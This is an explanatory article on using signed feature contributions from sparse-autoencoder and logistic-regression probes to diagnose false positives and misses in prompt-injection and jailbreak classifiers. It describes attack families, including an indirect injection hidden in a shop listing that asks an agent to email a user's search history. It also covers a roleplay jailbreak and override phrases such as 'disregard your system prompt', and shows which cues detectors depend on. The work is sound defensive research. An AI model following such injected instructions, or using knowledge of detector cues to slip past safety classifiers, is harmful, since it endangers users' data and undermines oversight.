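# Using signed feature contributions to find false positives and new attack patterns in a safety classifier

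## What is a safety classifier, and what does a signed contribution tell about its verdict?

A safety classifier is a model that labels an input to an AI system as benign or malicious. Companies put one in front of a chatbot or an agent (an AI system that reads mail and runs tools on a user's behalf) and use its verdict to let a prompt through, raise an alert or block it. Some safety classifiers reach their verdict by adding up one number per feature. A feature may be a word, a measured property of the text or a concept that researchers have located inside a language model. Each number is called a signed contribution, and it is positive if the feature pushes the verdict toward malicious and negative if it pushes toward benign. An engineer can use these contributions to see which features counted for or against a verdict.

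Malicious inputs are a mixed lot. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, sorts them into four families:

- Harmful requests ask outright for restricted content, such as ways of getting firearms illegally.
- Jailbreaks try to get past a model's safety training with roleplay or some other framing.
- Prompt injections try to replace the instructions that an AI system is supposed to follow. A direct injection comes in the user's own message. An indirect one sits in material that an agent reads while working, such as an email, a web page or the output of a tool.
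- Extraction attacks try to get hidden information out of the system, for instance a password in its instructions.

In one of Fomin's examples of an indirect injection, a laptop listing in an online shop has a polite request in place of the product description, asking to fetch the user's search history and email it to a stranger. The wording is harmless, and the request would be ordinary if the user had typed it. It is an attack because it appears in the product listing, so a classifier that only looks for malicious-sounding words will miss it.

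### The main kinds

Max Fomin works for Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. His study compares three kinds of safety classifier on 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious.

Fine-tuned text classifiers are language models trained further on labelled examples. Meta fine-tuned PromptGuard 2, a small model, to detect injections and jailbreaks, and LlamaGuard, a version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, to spot unsafe content in conversations. A language model used as a judge is a general model instructed to say whether a prompt is malicious, without further training on labelled examples. A probe is a small classifier, usually a logistic regression, trained on a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes a prompt. Fomin's main probe uses the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of the user's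 message.

The table shows the percentage of malicious inputs that each classifier flagged in Fomin's comparison. The last row instead shows the percentage of benign inputs that each classifier flagged. Fomin tested each dataset with a probe that had not been trained on it.

| | PromptGuard 2 | LlamaGuard | Llama as judge | Probe, threshold 0.5 | Probe, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7 | 97.4 | 85.8 | 69.7 | 64.7 |
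| Jailbreaks | 48.5 | 28.9 | 60.0 | 71.2 | 59.5 |
| Indirect injections | 37.3 | 27.4 | 7.1 | 66.7 | 53.1 |
| Injections in tool results | not applicable | not applicable | 21.5 | 99.2 | 91.5 |
| Extraction attacks | 100.0 | 15.2 | 31.8 | 79.2 | 68.7 |
| Benign inputs flagged | 0.4 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 3.7 |

No classifier is best in every category. LlamaGuard is far ahead on harmful requests, which Meta trained it to detect, but weak on most of the rest. The judge and the probe run on the same language model, yet the judge caught 7.1% of indirect injections and the probe caught 66.7%. The gap is less surprising given that the probe learned from labelled examples, while the judge had only an instruction. The judge's results also depend heavily on how that instruction is worded. Fomin tested four wordings and found that the judge detected between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, but the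 wording that reached 93% also flagged nine in ten harmless emails from one of the datasets.

The probe's score is easier to explain, an advantage the table doesn't show. A judge returns a word, and a fine-tuned text classifier returns a score after many layers of computation. A probe also sits on top of many layers, but its own step is a sum, so if the terms have names, a person can see what each one contributed to the score.

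### Errors, thresholds and the logit

A false positive is a benign input that the classifier flags as malicious, and a false negative is a malicious input that it passes as benign. The classifier flags any input that scores above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. When Fomin raised the probe's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of benign inputs flagged fell from 6.8% to 3.7%, and the share of jailbreaks caught fell from 71.2% to 59.5%. Even the lower rate means 370 false positives for every 10,000 benign prompts. Zenity Labs' own account of the work, *Looking Inside*, acknowledges that this rate is still high and treats the probe as one part of a larger detection system.

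Some detectors on the market flag most benign inputs, while others miss many attacks. Fomin also ran two fine-tuned text classifiers made to detect prompt injection. Deepset's caught 99.8% of malicious inputs but flagged 82.4% of benign ones. ProtectAI's flagged only 4.2% of benign inputs but missed every harmful request and 92% of indirect injections.

Logistic regression, the usual method for a probe, multiplies each feature's activation (how strongly the feature is present in the input) by a coefficient learned in training. Each product is one signed contribution. The sum of these contributions and a constant, the intercept, is the logit. The formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)) converts the logit into the probability that the input is malicious. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2.2 gives about 0.9, and a logit of −2.2 gives about 0.1. A logit above 0 therefore means that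 the classifier estimates the input is more likely malicious than benign.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

A probe on raw activations adds up thousands of products, hardly any of which can be named. Each product comes from one neuron, a single position in the list of activations, and most neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. If this one contributed +0.8 to a verdict of malicious, nobody could tell which of the four was responsible.

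The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, meaning a particular mixture of many neurons. This can work because only a few of the concepts occur in any one text.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network meant to undo the mixing. Its encoder turns an activation vector, which has 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B, into a much longer list with one entry per feature, and sets nearly all of the entries to zero. The SAE that Fomin used has 131,072 entries. A decoder then approximates the original vector by adding up the directions that belong to the remaining entries. In Bricken and colleagues' version, training penalises both the total activity of the features and errors in the rebuilt vector. This favours describing each vector with a few features that fit it well.

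Such a feature is easier to name because it tends to activate on a narrow range of texts. A researcher, or another language model, reads the texts that activate it most and writes down what they have in common. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, a short summary of the same research, lists DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text among the features found in a layer with 512 neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that SAE features scored as more interpretable than directions found by other methods, though the scoring was automatic. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) says that human analysis in early studies also suggested that SAE features are more interpretable.

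Features differ from neurons only in degree. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) points out that some neurons also stand for a single concept, perhaps because the most frequent or important features get their own neurons. Bricken and colleagues also leave open whether networks are made of such features or whether the features are just a convenient description. A feature's name can also be wrong, since it is only someone's summary of some texts.

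Zenity Labs wrote a prompt that used roleplay to ask for help building a bomb, then looked at the descriptions of the SAE features that fired. One was about questions on making explosives and other hazardous substances. Another was about jailbreaks that ask for a normal and an uncensored answer side by side. A third was about requests to play a robot, which many harmless users also make. A fourth was about chats from one public collection in which assistants had given wrong or potentially harmful answers, so that feature may reflect the source of the training data as much as the subject of bombs. Many more features fired, and Zenity Labs admits that some were hard to interpret or off topic.

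In that system, the probe on raw activations raises the alarm, and a second classifier, which Zenity trained on SAE features, provides the explanation. The contributions are exact for the second classifier but are a guess for the probe, and the guess is better when the two classifiers agree.

### A made-up example

A list of active features does not show whether each one raised or lowered the classifier's score. Suppose a prompt asks about poisonous gases and mentions a school worksheet, and only two features affect the score. The "dangerous chemicals" feature contributes +2.4, the "school homework phrasing" feature contributes −1.9, and the intercept is −1.0.

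| Part of the sum | Signed contribution |
|---|---|
| "Dangerous chemicals" | +2.4 |
| "School homework phrasing" | −1.9 |
| Intercept | −1.0 |
| Logit | −0.5 |

A logit of −0.5 gives a probability of about 0.38, so at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier passes the prompt as benign. Without the homework feature, the logit would have been +1.4 and the probability about 0.80, so the classifier would have flagged the prompt.

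Many explanation tools rank features by importance and drop the sign. Such a ranking would put "dangerous chemicals" first with 2.4 and "school homework phrasing" second with 1.9. It would look the same for a prompt on which both features pushed toward malicious, where the logit would be +3.3 and the probability about 0.96. A reader would also naturally take the top feature for the main reason behind the verdict, even though it pushed against that verdict.

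However, the signs do not show whether the verdict is right. The classifier was right to pass the prompt if it came from a pupil who wants to know why the worksheet warns against mixing two cleaning products, but wrong if it came from someone who means to hurt people and calls the question homework. The contributions could be identical in both cases, because they describe the classifier's arithmetic, which does not include the truth about the prompt. The arithmetic does not include the threshold either, so at a threshold of 0.3 the classifier would flag the same prompt with the same contributions.

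### Signed evidence before SAEs

Signed contributions don't require a language model. In the late 1990s, *Interpretable Boosted Naive Bayes Classification*, by Ridgeway, Madigan and colleagues, presented "evidence balance sheets" for medical decisions, with points measured in hundredths of a logit. For a patient who might need knee surgery, a knee that locks added 172 points and an unstable knee added 88, while the absence of swelling from fluid subtracted 62. In total, the evidence for surgery came to +317 and the evidence against it to −122, which left +195, or a probability of 88%.

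The idea came to security through spam filters. SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, tests each email against a set of rules and adds up the scores of those that apply. According to O'Reilly's *Ruleset and Scoring*, a score can be positive or negative. Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores* says that the filter calls an email spam at 5.0 points by default, and that an internet provider should probably raise this threshold to 8 or 10. Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, objected that nobody knows what such a score means. He used about 4,000 spam and 4,000 ordinary messages of his own to estimate the probability that an email containing a given word was spam. For each new message, he combined the probabilities of the fifteen words that gave the strongest evidence either way. Words such as "though" and "tonight" lowered the result as much as "unsubscribe" raised it.

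Graham listed the words his filter used to score one spam that got through. Taking logarithms turns his formula into a sum of signed contributions. Three words ("guarantee", "cgi" and "prices") pushed the score toward spam by about 10 in total, while the other twelve pushed it toward innocence by about 45. Those twelve included "perl", "python" and "morris", which were common in Graham's real mail because he wrote about programming languages and had a friend called Morris. The negative contributions show that the filter missed this spam because it happened to share vocabulary with that mail.

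*Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) describes an Android malware detector that checks each app for about 545,000 possible features, such as permissions, function calls and network addresses. The detector adds up a learned weight for each feature present, and it caught 94% of malware while flagging 1% of benign apps. To explain a detection, it shows the user the features that added most to the app's malicious score. For FakeInstaller, a family of malware that sends expensive text messages, the function for sending texts had the largest average weight, 1.12.

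That display left out the benign features, so it could only partly explain the detector's false positives. Arp and colleagues found that most of these were apps that sent texts and read sensitive data for legitimate reasons, and that they often showed very little benign behaviour to offset this. A user shown only the top malicious features would learn about the suspicious behaviour but not about the lack of benign behaviour.

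A security team could use signed contributions in four ways today. It could investigate why the classifier flagged a benign prompt and why it missed an attack, as Arp and colleagues and Graham did. It could look for shortcut features, which predict the label in the training data for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. Fomin does this by checking whether a coefficient survives when a dataset is left out of training. The team could also group malicious prompts by their contributions to look for kinds of attack that nobody has labelled yet.

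## How are signed contributions calculated for a single prompt?

Calculating signed contributions for a single prompt requires a language model, an SAE for one of its layers, and a classifier that takes the SAE's features as input. Fomin's explanatory classifier uses features from an SAE for layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B, whose layers Fomin numbers from 0 to 31. Layer 27 was the deepest layer for which a ready-made SAE existed.

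### From the prompt to a probability

The calculation has six steps:

1. Put the prompt into the model's chat template, the standard layout that marks who wrote each message and lists any tools the model may use.
2. Run the model once and save the activation vector h at the chosen layer and token. The model doesn't need to write an answer.
3. Encode h with the SAE. For each feature, the encoder takes a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers in h, adds a constant and replaces a negative result with zero. The result for feature j is its activation, z_j.
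4. Multiply each z_j by the feature's coefficient, w_j, to get its signed contribution.
5. Add up the contributions and the intercept b to get the logit.
6. Convert the logit into a probability and compare it with the threshold.

Steps 4 and 5 amount to this formula:

logit = z_1 w_1 + z_2 w_2 + … + b

The sum has 131,072 products, but a feature with an activation of zero contributes zero. Fomin gives an average of 47 active features per token, so a person could read the complete list for one prompt. The number varies from prompt to prompt because the SAE uses BatchTopK. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* explains that this method limits the number of active features across a batch of samples rather than in each sample separately.

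Step 3 never produces a negative activation, so the sign of a contribution always comes from the coefficient. A given feature therefore pushes in the same direction on every prompt in which it is active, though with varying strength. Neuron activations, by contrast, can be negative, so the same neuron with the same coefficient may push toward malicious on one prompt and toward benign on another.

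A logit is the logarithm of the odds, so a contribution of +0.69 doubles the odds that the input is malicious and a contribution of −0.69 halves them. The resulting change in probability depends on the sum of the other terms. A contribution of +2 raises the probability from 27% to 73% if the other terms add up to −1, but only from 98.2% to 99.8% if they add up to +4.

Many engineers standardise features before training a classifier, by subtracting each feature's average and dividing by its standard deviation. This changes the contributions but not the logit. Suppose a feature has an average activation of 3.0, a standard deviation of 1.5 and a coefficient of 0.8. On a prompt where the feature is inactive, it contributes 0.8 × (0 − 3.0) / 1.5 = −1.6. The same classifier can be written for the original activations, with a coefficient of about 0.53 and an intercept that is 1.6 lower. The inactive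 feature then contributes zero. Both versions are correct, but readers need to know which one is in use, because a contribution toward benign may only mean that the feature was absent.

### Explaining a probe on raw activations

In Zenity's system, the alarm comes from another classifier, the probe on raw activations. An engineer can also use the SAE's decoder to break down that probe's score by SAE feature.

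*SAGE* (2025), which presents an automated system for describing SAE features, gives the decoder's standard form: each feature's direction times its activation, added up, plus a constant vector. The rebuilt vector is never quite equal to h, so the full equation needs an error term:

h = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + b_dec + error

Here d_j is the direction of feature j, b_dec is the constant vector, and the error is defined as h minus the rebuilt vector, so the equation is exact.

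The raw probe has a weight for each of the 4,096 numbers in h. Call this list of weights w. Its logit is w·h + b, where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. Putting the equation for h into this formula gives:

w·h + b = z_1 (w·d_1) + z_2 (w·d_2) + … + w·b_dec + b + w·error

w·d_j takes the place of the coefficient. It is positive if moving along the feature's direction raises the probe's score and negative if doing so lowers it. w·b_dec and b are the same for every prompt, so their sum is the intercept. The last term, w·error, varies from prompt to prompt and doesn't belong to any feature.

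*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses a shorter version of this calculation to find which SAE features a probe uses. It approximates the probe's output by the feature terms alone, without b_dec or the error, and ranks features by the magnitude of a score that doesn't depend on their activations. This is a reasonable way to find the concepts a probe is sensitive to in general, but it can't explain a single verdict, because the ranking is the same for every prompt and doesn't show the signs.

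### Why the error term has to be in the report

The error can decide the verdict. In this made-up example, a raw probe flags a message to a shop's chatbot, and only two features are active:

| Part of the sum | Value |
|---|---|
| "Asks for instructions" | +4.0 |
| "Customer service" | −3.2 |
| Constants (w·b_dec + b) | −1.5 |
| Subtotal | −0.7 |
| Error term (w·error) | +2.2 |
| Logit | +1.5 |

The probe gives a probability of 0.82 and flags the message at a threshold of 0.5. The features and constants alone would give 0.33, a benign verdict. An analyst who saw only the two features might conclude that the request for instructions outweighed the customer service wording, but something the SAE failed to capture pushed the probability above the threshold.

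Even with a good SAE, the reconstruction error can have a large effect on the probe's score. SAE training keeps the total error small across all directions, but the probe's score depends on only one direction, w. If an SAE recovers 90% of the squared length of h, the error is still about 32% as long as h. An error of that size would hardly affect the score in most directions, but if it lies along w, it may be larger than the margin between the score and the threshold.

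Part of the SAE's error is systematic. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) estimates how much of an SAE's error a linear function of the original activation can predict. In a check on synthetic data with known amounts of added noise, the estimates accurately tracked those amounts. Predictable error can recur on similar prompts, so a probe may have learned to use it. If w·error is regularly positive on one type of attack, the probe is probably detecting a sign of attack that the SAE has no feature for.

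The error term is easy to report because the engineer only has to run the decoder, subtract its output from h and multiply the difference by w. If the result is larger than the margin to the threshold, the named features aren't enough to determine the verdict, and the engineer should say so in the report.

The calculation also fails if the probe and the SAE use different scales. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026), for example, trains its SAEs on activations standardised neuron by neuron. The SAE's directions are therefore in the standardised space, while the weights of a probe trained on ordinary activations are in the original space. Before computing w·d_j, an engineer must multiply each weight by its neuron's standard deviation and add the dot product of the original weights and the neuron means to the constant term. Without this conversion, the contributions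 still look plausible but don't add up to the probe's logit.

### How this differs from a classifier trained on SAE features

A classifier trained on SAE features has no error term, because its input excludes the part of h that the SAE did not reconstruct. But it has to learn its coefficients from the labels, whereas the decoder method needs no further training because w·d_j can be computed from the probe and the SAE.

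The two methods may divide contributions differently between features. Suppose "roleplay" and "uncensored persona" are active on almost the same training prompts. A classifier trained on SAE features could put a large coefficient on one and none on the other, or split the weight between them, and would score those prompts about equally well either way. Fomin's classifiers use a penalty on large coefficients, which tends to split the weight. In the decoder method, the split depends on how closely each feature's direction aligns with w. An SAE with 131,072 directions in 4,096 dimensions can't keep them all at right angles, so a feature may get a sizeable w·d_j merely because its direction is similar to that of a more relevant feature.

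The two classifiers may disagree about a prompt, so an engineer should compute both logits before using one classifier to explain the other. If the raw probe flagged the prompt, the decoder method is the better choice as long as the error term is small, because it describes the probe itself.

Signed contributions can't be calculated for Fomin's main probe at present, because the probe reads layer 31 and the SAE belongs to layer 27, so the SAE's features don't rebuild the vector that the probe uses. A raw probe at layer 27 would solve the problem, apparently without losing accuracy. Fomin trained one in a comparison of layers, and it correctly classified 82.3% of prompts from unseen datasets, against 81.8% for the probe at layer 31.

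The contributions explain the safety classifier, not Llama. Fomin points out that they don't come from interventions on the language model. A contribution of +3 from "roleplay" means that roleplay raised the classifier's score, but not that it would make Llama answer a harmful request.

### The choice of token

A prompt has one activation vector per token at each layer, so the engineer has to choose one token's vector or combine several. In a model like Llama, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the last token of the message is the first whose activations can reflect the whole message.

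Fomin reads the model's activations at the token that closes the user's message. The chat template then adds four more tokens to open the assistant's turn. These contain nothing from the user, but reading at the last of them instead changes the results a great deal. With raw activations from layer 31, the change lowered accuracy on a dataset of email injections from 71% to 29% and raised accuracy on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 43% to 65%.

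The SAE classifier's results also changed with token position. Fomin measured its AUC, the chance that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random benign one. The AUC was 0.904 at the last token and 0.867 at the closing marker, but 46% of the top features at the last token were shortcut features, compared with 30% at the closing marker. An engineer who chose the position by AUC alone would choose the last token and get explanations with more shortcut features.

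The choice of layer also affects accuracy. On BIPIA, a dataset in which 95% of the prompts are indirect injections, a raw probe classified 63% of prompts correctly at layer 31, 60% at layer 27 and only 7% at layer 19.

Coefficients learned at one token position or layer don't apply at another. Contributions from two positions come from different classifiers, so an analyst can't compare their sizes directly. Contributions from a single token also don't show where in the prompt the evidence appeared. If the "asks to send data" feature is active at the closing marker of a long email, the analyst knows the model carried this information to the end, but not which sentence it came from.

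### Pooling several tokens

Pooling combines the values from several tokens into one. With mean pooling, each feature's activation is its average over all the tokens. The contribution then splits exactly into one share per token, so a display could highlight the words that raised or lowered the score. However, averaging dilutes features that are active on only a few tokens. A feature with an activation of 6 on five tokens of a 600-token email and zero on the rest has an average of only 0.05, so a short injection in a long document may hardly affect the score.

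Max pooling takes each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. A short injection keeps its full strength, and each contribution can be traced to a single token. But the sum may combine "explosives" from the first paragraph with "asks for instructions" from the last, even if the two are unrelated. Each feature also has more chances to reach a high value in a longer prompt, so positive and negative contributions both tend to grow in magnitude with length.

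Another option is to score each part of the prompt separately and keep the highest score. Fomin ran PromptGuard 2 this way on long inputs, in chunks of 512 tokens. For a classifier that sums feature contributions, the contributions should come from the highest-scoring part, because averaging over the whole prompt would give the contributions to a different score.

Encoding each token and then averaging the features gives a different result from averaging the raw activations and then encoding the average, because the encoder sets negative values to zero. For a raw probe that uses mean pooling, encoding first keeps the decoder equation exact, so the average of h equals the sum of each averaged feature times its direction, plus b_dec and the average error.

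### A worked example

Fomin gives the figures for one jailbreak, which asks the model to play an AI from a universe without restrictions and to discuss making energetic materials. The classifier's score is 0.896, so it correctly flags the prompt at a threshold of 0.5. Fomin lists these ten features as the largest by size of contribution (small mismatches between the columns are due to rounding):

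| Feature label | Coefficient | Activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic roleplay | +9.84 | 1.62 | +15.89 |
| Harmful AI responses | +17.55 | 0.77 | +13.44 |
| Non-English/encoding | +1.77 | 6.09 | +10.79 |
| Dual-mode jailbreaks | +4.04 | 1.00 | +4.05 |
| Chemical/explosive | +3.22 | 0.98 | +3.16 |
| Robot/persona roleplay | +2.88 | 1.05 | +3.01 |
| "Ignore safety" | +3.88 | 0.64 | +2.50 |
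| Inappropriate with minors | +5.97 | 0.38 | +2.29 |
| Garbled characters | +1.92 | 1.18 | +2.27 |
| Multilingual | +2.40 | 0.94 | +2.27 |

Ranking the ten features by coefficient would give quite a different order. "Non-English/encoding" has the smallest coefficient but ranks third by contribution because its activation is almost four times the next highest.

All ten contributions in the table are positive, and they add up to +59.67. A probability of 0.896 corresponds to a logit of ln(0.896 / 0.104), or about 2.15. The intercept and the remaining features, which the table omits, must therefore contribute about −57.5, nearly canceling the ten listed features.

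There are several possible sources for it:

- **Many small negative contributions.** If the table really ranks features by size, no unlisted feature contributes more than 2.27 in either direction. With an intercept of zero, it would take at least 26 more features to reach −57.5, nearly all of them close to that limit. If the prompt had the average 47 active features, the other 37 would have to contribute about −1.55 each. This is possible, but it would be strange for the ten largest contributions to be positive and almost all the others negative.
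- **A large negative intercept.** The balance of the training data doesn't call for one. With 47% of prompts malicious, it would justify an intercept of only about −0.1. A much lower value would make sense if some features with positive coefficients were active on almost every prompt and the intercept had to cancel them out.
- **Large negative contributions that the table leaves out.** This would be the case if Fomin sorted the features from most positive to most negative and printed the top ten. A few benign features might then have come close to letting the jailbreak through, which an analyst would very much want to know.
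- **More active features than the average suggests.** A BatchTopK SAE needs a cut-off to remove weak activations when it processes a single prompt. Fomin's formula only removes negative ones. If the code follows the formula literally, hundreds of weak features could add up to a large negative number.

The score of 0.896 could also have come from the raw probe, in which case the table wouldn't have to add up to it. This seems less likely, because Fomin gives the formula for the SAE classifier just before the example.

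Readers should be able to settle most of these questions with the released code. It includes the training procedure but not the trained classifiers or saved activations, so they would have to retrain the classifier, run the prompt through it and print every term.

### A correct verdict with doubtful evidence

Fomin reads the table as evidence that the classifier picked up several real signs of attack, and names five features: the three about roleplay and dual-mode jailbreaks, the one about chemicals, and "ignore safety". These features fit the prompt and together contribute +28.61, a little less than half of the listed total. "Harmful AI responses" adds another +13.44, but Zenity Labs linked this feature to one public chat collection, so it is weaker evidence of an attack.

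The remaining +17.62 comes from four features whose labels don't fit the prompt, which is in ordinary English and doesn't mention minors. "Non-English/encoding" alone adds +10.79, which multiplies the odds of a malicious verdict by about 49,000. Without that contribution, and with everything else unchanged, the logit would be about −8.6 and the probability about 0.02%.

Each of the ten contributions is larger than the final logit of 2.15, so removing any one of them, even "Multilingual", would change the verdict to benign. The non-English feature is therefore not uniquely decisive, but the figure of −8.6 does show that the verdict depends on a large term with no obvious connection to the attack.

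The label may be wrong. Fomin based it on the feature's strongest examples on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, and those examples may not show what the feature does at the closing marker of an English message.

The feature may also be active at that marker on nearly every prompt. Its +10.79 would then be almost constant, which a negative intercept would cancel, and it wouldn't help distinguish this jailbreak from other prompts. SHAP, an attribution method that measures each feature against its average, would give it a contribution close to zero. Or the feature may be a shortcut that happened to occur with attacks in the training data.

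To narrow this down, an analyst could run a few hundred ordinary English prompts through the model and record the feature's activation at the same token. If the activation were around 6 on most of them, the feature would be working as a constant. If the feature were usually inactive, the analyst would have to find out what this jailbreak has in common with the other prompts that activate it.

### What a full report should show

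A full report on a verdict should list the largest positive and largest negative contributions separately, since a single ranking can leave out one side. It should also give the intercept and the sum of all remaining features, so that the reader can check that the parts add up to the logit. For a raw probe explained through the decoder, the report also needs the error term. It should state the layer, token and pooling method, because changing any of them changes the numbers for the same prompt.

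For the roleplay prompt, Fomin's figures fill in only part of such a report:

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Layer and token | Layer 27, end of the user's message |
| Ten listed contributions | +59.67 |
| Negative contributions | Missing |
| Intercept | Missing |
| All unlisted features and the intercept together | About −57.5 |
| Logit | +2.15 |
| Margin at a threshold of 0.5 | +2.15 |
| Margin at a threshold of 0.9 | −0.04 |

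The margin is the prompt's logit minus the threshold's logit, which is 0 for a threshold of 0.5 and about 2.20 for a threshold of 0.9. At 0.9, the SAE classifier would have labeled this jailbreak benign by a margin of 0.04, and the same ten features would still have topped the list.

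## What do signed contributions show about false alarms?

The signed contributions for a few hundred false positives may show that a handful of features cause most of a classifier's false positives. It is hard to generalise from the contributions for just one.

Attacks are rare in most real traffic, so false positives can far outnumber correct flags. Shire and Kim (2026) calculated this in *PIDS-Bench* for a fine-tuned text classifier that flags about 1% of ordinary benign prompts. If one prompt in ten is an attack, 89% of the classifier's flags are correct, but if one in a thousand is, only 7% are correct. At that lower rate, it raises about 13 false positives for every attack it catches.

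### How to review false positives

An engineer can review them in six steps:

1. Collect benign inputs that the classifier flagged, preferably from the system it will protect, and some benign inputs that it passed.
2. For each flagged input, rank the positive contributions and note the margin over the threshold.
3. Subtract each feature's average contribution on the benign inputs that passed. Features that are active on nearly every prompt then drop down the ranking.
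4. Group the flagged inputs by the feature that now ranks first.
5. Read examples from each large group and work out which words, format or topic they share.
6. Edit the suspected cue without changing the meaning, run the new text through the language model and the classifier, and compare the scores.

A contribution larger than the margin is enough to decide the verdict, but often several smaller contributions together push the score over the threshold. The leading feature is therefore only a convenient way to sort the cases.

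The last step is necessary because the contributions don't show what in the text activated a feature. Suppose a classifier flags the question "Can I ignore this warning in my code?", and the engineer suspects the word "ignore". These made-up figures show the result of replacing it with "leave":

| Part of the sum | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| "Override instructions" | +2.6 | +0.3 |
| "Programming help" | −1.8 | −1.9 |
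| All other features | +1.3 | +1.2 |
| Intercept | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Logit | +1.1 | −1.4 |
| Probability | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The logit fell by 2.5, and 2.3 of that came from the suspected feature, so the guess about "ignore" was right. If the feature had stayed at +2.6, something else in the question would have been activating it. The engineer should also try an unrelated edit, such as changing "warning" to "message", because almost any change moves the score a little.

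In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran a large edit-and-rescore test on detectors that don't provide signed contributions, using benign tool outputs from AgentDojo, a simulated environment for testing agents. PIGuard, a fine-tuned text classifier, gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a message that only confirmed a password change. AgentDojo writes its outputs in YAML, a format that puts a name before each value. When Liu removed the names, PIGuard's false positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while the share of attacks it caught stayed about the same, at 73% to 74%. The names therefore accounted for about two thirds of the false positives. The test doesn't show whether the layout or particular words among the names raised the scores, and a list of signed contributions would help separate the two.

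### Why the contributions can't prove a false positive

As with the question about the school worksheet, contributions don't show the sender's intent. Odd contributions don't prove a false alarm either. In Fomin's roleplay jailbreak, about 30% of the listed total came from features whose labels didn't fit the prompt, yet the verdict was correct. Someone has to judge the intent, ideally before seeing the contributions, because they could sway the judgement.

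People can agree closely on whether a prompt is benign if the question is clear. Shire and Kim had a second person label 200 prompts from their benign test set without seeing the first person's labels or any detector's predictions. The two labelers agreed on whether a prompt was benign in 199 cases, but they agreed on whether it was related to security in only about three quarters.

Labels are less reliable when the definition of an attack is vague. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (Nguyen, Le et al., 2026) describes a detector for a platform where medical students practise on simulated patients. The detector scores each message for professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behaviour and distraction from the task, and a second classifier uses the four scores to decide whether the message is a jailbreak attempt. The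 published rates imply that the logistic regression version flagged 74 of 281 test messages, of which 22 were false positives according to the labels.

Some of those labels are doubtful. Most of the classifiers tested by Nguyen and colleagues flagged "You and me both, brother!" The annotators had labelled it benign, although the study counts a decline in professionalism as a sign of a jailbreak. They had also labelled "You seem a little disoriented. Does this happen often?" as a jailbreak attempt, although a doctor might well ask it. A reviewer who trusted these labels would try to fix the classifier when the label may be wrong.

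Contributions are still useful for deciding which flags to review first, such as those that depend on a single feature about format or topic. But the reviewer also needs a random sample of the other flags, because a false positive can have a plausible list of contributions. The sample gives a fair estimate of how many flags are wrong, which the hand-picked cases can't.

### What word weights showed in two detectors

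Anyone can directly read the coefficients of a detector that adds up word scores. Shire and Kim trained a logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which count words and two-word phrases but give less weight to those that appear in many texts. They tested it on 872 benign prompts from public datasets, chosen because they discuss security, instructions, system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and similar topics. The detector flagged 46% of them.

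The detector's large positive coefficients included "disregard", "instructions", "system", "tool" and "hidden". Words about overriding instructions appeared in 23% of the 872 benign prompts, and words about systems, tools or context appeared in 39%. The detector gave a probability of 0.72 to a request to explain why "disregard your system prompt" is a risky phrase, and 0.85 to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists attacks.

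The second request scored higher even though it doesn't contain "disregard". Explaining the difference requires the contribution of every word in both prompts, not just the coefficients. Shire and Kim set aside the words with the highest coefficients, such as "and", "the" and "you", as too general to be informative. A reviewer should include them because they may raise the score of almost any long prompt.

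*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (Luo and Gowda, 2026) examined a similar TF-IDF detector that uses a model's answer, rather than the user's prompt, to detect successful jailbreaks. The features that pushed most strongly toward "successful jailbreak" included "start by", "the following", "here are" and "you should". None of the top 50 was explicitly about harm, and 32% were phrases typical of step-by-step instructions. Phrases such as "can not" and "unfortunately" pushed the other way, as did words from formal essays, such as "therefore" and "conclusion".

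This explains one of the detector's false positives. A model refused to help with a threatening message, then offered some sources of support, introduced by "here are". The detector flagged the refusal as a successful jailbreak. Luo and Gowda attribute the error to its instructional style, which fits the coefficients. Spelling may also have contributed. The refusal contained "cannot", but the feature that pushes toward "safe" is "can not", written as two words. If the software treated them as different, the clearest sign of a refusal contributed nothing to the score. A full list of contributions for this answer would show whether that happened.

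The same reliance on style also causes misses. Only 3 of 16 successful jailbreaks of one model, and 1 of 4 of another, contained any of the four instructional phrases. The samples are small, and the labels came from automatic rules rather than people, so these proportions could easily change with more data. The list of coefficients is firmer evidence because it describes the detector itself.

### Do probes have the same problem?

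In *False Sense of Security* (2025), Wang, Wei and colleagues tested whether probes respond to meaning more than to particular words, as one might expect of classifiers that read a language model's activations. The final version appeared in the Findings of ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026. They tested probes on Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The main probes were support vector machines, another standard kind of classifier, trained on the last token's activations at the last layer. Logistic regression gave similar results in the one model where they compared the two.

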